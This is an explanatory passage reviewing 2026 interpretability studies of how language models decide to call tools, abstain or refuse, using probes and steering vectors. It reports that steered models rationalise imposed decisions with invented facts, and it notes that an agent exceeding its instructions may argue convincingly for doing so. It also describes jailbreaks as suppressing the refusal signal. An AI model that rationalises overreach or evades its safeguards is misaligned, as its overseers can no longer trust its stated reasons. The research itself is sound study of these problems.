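Anthropic still recommends that users review actions themselves when making important changes to live systems. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. The tester study offers limited support for this advice. Testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so fatigue explains only part of their failure to refuse them. A person who has chosen to inspect a few commands on their own system may well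 do better, but the study did not test that.

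## What internal states reveal about decisions to act

When a model decides whether and how to intervene in one stream of text, it leaves no separate record of the first decision, unlike a permission classifier, which records its verdicts. The model may still represent the two decisions separately in its internal activity. If it does, an engineer could read and adjust the decision to intervene without training a second model. Because the tests require access to this internal activity, researchers have looked for these separate representations in open models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

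### How a probe works, and what it can't prove

To train a linear probe, an engineer runs the model on hundreds or thousands of prompts and records a layer's hidden state h at the last token before the reply. Each prompt has a label, such as 1 if the model needs a tool to answer it and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for a list of weights w and a constant b that make

**σ(w · h + b)**

match the labels as closely as possible. Here w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. With h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1, the total is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The model itself doesn't change.

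A probe that works on new prompts shows that the hidden state contains enough information to predict the label, but not that the model uses this information. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted from the hidden state which of several tools a request needed, but a separate text encoder given only the request did about as well, so the hidden state may just have reflected the topic. A probe can also pick up the words the model is about to write. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a probe for refusals by Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all of which opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The probe mostly detected that opening rather than a general representation of what the model knew.

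Changing the signal gives better evidence. An engineer averages the hidden states for each of two groups of prompts, such as those that led to a tool call and those that didn't, and subtracts the second average from the first. Adding the resulting vector to the hidden state should produce tool calls, subtracting it should prevent them, and a random vector of the same length should do neither. Conditional steering of refusals uses the same operation.

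### Needing a tool and calling one

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built 18 kinds of task with easy, medium and hard versions. An easy calculation might be 20 + 20, while a hard one involved numbers in the trillions. A task counted as needing a tool if the model failed without one. After training on 900 tasks, a probe predicted whether 2,250 others needed a tool before the model had written anything, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. Within each difficulty level, AUROCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, so the probe did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones.

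The models' behaviour was much less selective. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Prompts that discouraged tool use also tended to suppress calls on the hard tasks. When Llama 3.1 8B had to reason first about whether it needed a tool, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the call but never produced a valid one.

Sun and colleagues therefore used the probe as a gate. The system begins the reply with a sentence stating whether the task needs a tool, based on the probe's output, and the model continues from there. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The best alternative with similar accuracy cut calls by only 4.2%. The Llama models partly ignored the opening sentence, so controlling them required forcing the format of the reply.

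*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) investigates why models make these mistakes by training one probe to predict whether the model needs a tool and another to predict whether it is about to call one. The models had a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions from TruthfulQA. A question counted as needing a tool if the model got it wrong at least once in ten attempts. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it did. The last column shows the result of replacing the model's choice with the need probe's prediction on held-out questions.

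| | Needed, not called | Called, not needed | All mismatches | If it never called | Probe decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 | 14.5 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 17.9 | 13.2 | 31.1 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 15.9 | 14.9 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The fifth column is calculated from the paper's counts. Qwen needed the calculator so rarely that taking it away would have removed most of the mismatches. The probe's value is clearest for Llama on arithmetic, where never calling the calculator would have been slightly worse than the model's own choices.

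In most mismatches, the need probe was right and the model's action was wrong, often when the probe's output was close to 0 or 1. The directions of the two probes were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the token where the model starts its reply. Cheng and colleagues conclude that models recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it, which they call a *knowing-doing gap*.

This evidence is too weak to show that the model knows when it needs a tool. The probe learned from labelled examples of the model's failures, but the model received no such feedback. A probe can learn to predict failure on a long sum from visible features such as its length, even if the model makes no such prediction. The signal was weaker for factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they needed a tool, the answers were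 only weakly related to whether they did.

The angle between the probes is also weaker evidence than it looks. The hidden state of an 8B model has 4,096 numbers, and the probes had at most 2,800 training examples, so many different directions would have fitted the examples equally well. The definition of need is broad enough to include a question that the model gets right nine times in ten, although by Horvitz's rule an expensive tool call might not be worth making for it.

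Cheng and colleagues tested the action signal causally by pushing the hidden state along its direction, which corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions. They didn't push along the need direction, arguing that a model's output can't show what the model has recognised. But they could have checked whether such a push changed the number of calls. If it didn't, the need signal would be useful to an engineer even though the model didn't use it.

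### A default to call, and how wording suppresses it

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) isolated the decision to call a tool by changing one verb in the prompt. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to *write* a function but answered in text when asked to *discuss* the same function. They collected pairs of prompts in which such a change reversed the decision, then averaged the difference between the hidden states at layer 24. On 200 held-out pairs, adding this vector produced a tool call on every "discuss"-type prompt, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write"-type prompt.

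The effect was weaker outside these selected pairs. In long customer-support sessions with 16 to 43 tools, subtracting the vector removed 37% of tool calls and adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls. A random vector changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

The prompt's format determined whether the model called a tool by default. With the full prompt, the probability of a tool call was 0.85 after a neutral request and 0.004 after a request for analysis. Both probabilities were almost zero without the template that shows how to write a tool call, and almost 1 with only the template. A verb like "discuss" suppressed tool calls by activating internal features that opposed the tool-call vector. Switching off five of these features, out of about 655,000, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from zero to 25.5%. Suppression also outweighed promotion in the six other models that Gong and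 colleagues tested.

All three teams found that a model's internal activity before its first word can predict or control whether it calls a tool, but they explain mistakes differently. In the accounts from Sun's and Cheng's teams, the model has information about whether it needs the tool, but that information doesn't reach the action. In Gong's account, the template makes the model call tools by default, the wording of the request suppresses calls, and the model's ability to do the task plays no role. This would explain the needless calls on easy tasks, but not why Llama so often attempted hard arithmetic without the calculator. Both explanations could be right if the features that suppress calls respond strongly to wording and only weakly to difficulty. None of the teams tested whether changing the model's internal signal of need affects those features.

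The choice of tool seems partly separate from the decision to call one. Wu and colleagues averaged a model's hidden states over two or three sample requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the hidden states for a new request. This switched the call to the tool they targeted in 56–78% of pairs across eight models. Near the end of a network, adding the difference may only raise the score of the tool's name, but in the middle layers of three models it switched more calls than adding a vector built from the output weights for the names.

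By contrast, Gong and colleagues derived their vector from coding prompts, but once they adjusted its length, it also produced calls to web search, database and email tools. This is the best evidence that a jointly trained model keeps the two decisions partly separate. It is incomplete because neither team compared both kinds of vector in one model, and Gong and colleagues didn't check whether the resulting calls were sensible.

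### Decisions that come before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe of a reasoning model's internal states could predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would end by calling a tool. The AUROC was above 0.90 for both models tested, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on both tool-use benchmarks. The signal weakened early in the reasoning and then recovered. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end in over 80% of cases.

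Early prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning was unnecessary. If a user asks for a song and the only tool controls the volume, anyone could predict that a competent model won't call it. The verdicts at the start and end of the reasoning also differed in up to a fifth of cases, and some of those differences may reflect real changes in the decision.

The researchers then pushed the models towards or away from calling a tool. The strongest push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction. Pushing with a vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. When a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" and only the volume control was available, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. When pushed towards calling a tool, it still described this problem, but then argued that the volume control must be the right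 function and set the volume to 100. A push away from calling a tool stopped it from searching for a hair salon in Pleasanton. It wrote at length about the user not having named the state, then asked for more information.

Two language models judged how the reasoning had changed. On one benchmark, their judgments agreed in 58 cases where the push had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. On the same benchmark, the push towards a call succeeded more often when Qwen reasoned first (62% of the time) than when it didn't (29%).

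The experiment by Esakkiraja and colleagues shows that a model can write a plausible argument for a decision that someone has imposed on it. It doesn't show that the early state alone fixes the outcome, because the researchers calculated the vector from activity before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote.

This limits what an overseer can learn from a model's stated reasons for intervening. Suppose the spreadsheet assistant interrupts to say that the total leaves out row 14. That can be true and useful even if the assistant interrupted for another reason, which might be a prompt format that makes speaking the default. To test whether the omission caused the interruption, the overseer could correct the formula and see whether the assistant still interrupts. The finding also supports Anthropic's choice to hide the agent's explanations from Claude Code's permission classifier,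 since an agent that is about to exceed its instructions may write a convincing case for doing so.

### Why models answer when they should abstain

Like tool calls, answers to impossible questions may come from a strong tendency that a weaker signal fails to stop. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models on questions with and without valid answers. At the end of each prompt, they calculated

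**margin = best score for a token that begins an answer − best score for a token that begins an abstention**

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. On unanswerable questions, the margin was still positive 27% of the time.

To find the source of the margin, the team gave each component of the network a trainable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (on). They trained the settings to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing either every setting towards 1 or every setting towards 0. The components whose settings did not follow this push make up the *commit-abstain circuit*, typically about 5% of the network. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the result.

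Strengthening the late components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32% to 42%. The models became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. Removing the early components turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, so these components do not simply push the models toward answering. Removing them also made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

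A small classifier that read each component of the circuit separately made the right decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own margin, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. A similar classifier that read randomly chosen components reached only 69%. HaMI, a detector that reads the model's internal activity without using information about the circuit, reached 79%, so most of the practical gain doesn't depend on understanding the mechanism.

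Nguyen and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which had worked well for Zhang and colleagues on questions with known answers. In Nguyen's tests, its average AUROC was 0.53, barely above chance, which fits Wagner's distinction between wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and danger

A model may also decline because a question is ambiguous or a request is dangerous. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) points out that researchers had mostly studied refusals for ignorance and for safety separately. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared all three reasons in Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should cause abstention. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, but adding "2006" makes it clear.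 They derived one abstention direction from each set of 64 pairs.

Pushing the model's middle-layer activations along the direction for one reason to abstain (ignorance, ambiguity or safety) changed how often it abstained for that reason, and sometimes for the others. The ignorance and safety directions each affected all three kinds of abstention. The ambiguity direction affected abstention from ambiguity and ignorance but not safety refusals. The cosine similarities between the most effective directions were 0.19 for ignorance and safety, 0.16 for ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 for ambiguity and safety. Unrelated directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably real.

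Even a small overlap can have side effects. When asked who played a nonexistent character, the model at first said that it didn't recall the character. After the researchers subtracted the *safety* direction, it named a made-up actress. Steering a model to reduce needless safety refusals could therefore also lead to more fabricated answers. Itai and colleagues built their test prompts in the same way as the prompts they used to find the directions, so the effects may be weaker on ordinary questions.

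Lindsey and others found a different default from the one Nguyen and colleagues describe. In Lindsey's account, a model refuses by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress the refusal. When those features misfire, the model makes something up. The two accounts come from different models and kinds of question, so both could be right, but the difference is a reason not to assume that every model answers by default.

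### Recognising harm without refusing

The clearest case of separate signals comes from safety refusals. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states at two points in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. Hidden states at the first point grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to give the wrong response. Those at the second point grouped by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, they found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions for harm and refusal.

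Pushing along either the harm direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The team therefore added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request to bake a cake, the model answered "No". Pushing along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore produced words of refusal even when they denied an obvious harm, whereas the harm direction changed how the model classified the request.

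This is stronger evidence than the knowing-doing gap in tool use, because the researchers manipulated both signals. It also helps explain some *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), which suppressed the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a detector. On prompts that had led Qwen2 to give harmful answers, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) instead trains models to couple the two signals, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

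### Is an external gate easier to understand than a probe?

A probe of a joint model estimates what the model is about to do, and the estimate can be wrong. An external gate's decision determines what the system does, but so does a probe's estimate when the system acts on it, as in Sun and colleagues' design. External gates have a practical advantage because they can work with a commercial model whose internal activity is inaccessible.

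The decisions of a linear probe or a separate classifier are not necessarily easy to explain. A linear probe's arithmetic is simple, but its inputs are thousands of unnamed numbers. Claude Code's permission classifier can output written reasons, but it is itself a language model, and its reasons may be rationalisations like those Esakkiraja and colleagues produced. Copilot's early filter was easier to explain than either because it added up 11 named features, not because it was separate from the generator.

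Experiments on a model's internals can reveal causes that a log of its verdicts would not show. Given Gong and colleagues' results, a developer whose assistant calls tools too often might examine the prompt's format template before training a gate. But identifying the template as a cause took hundreds of matched prompts and full access to the models, and the developer would still have to check whether the finding applies to their own model.
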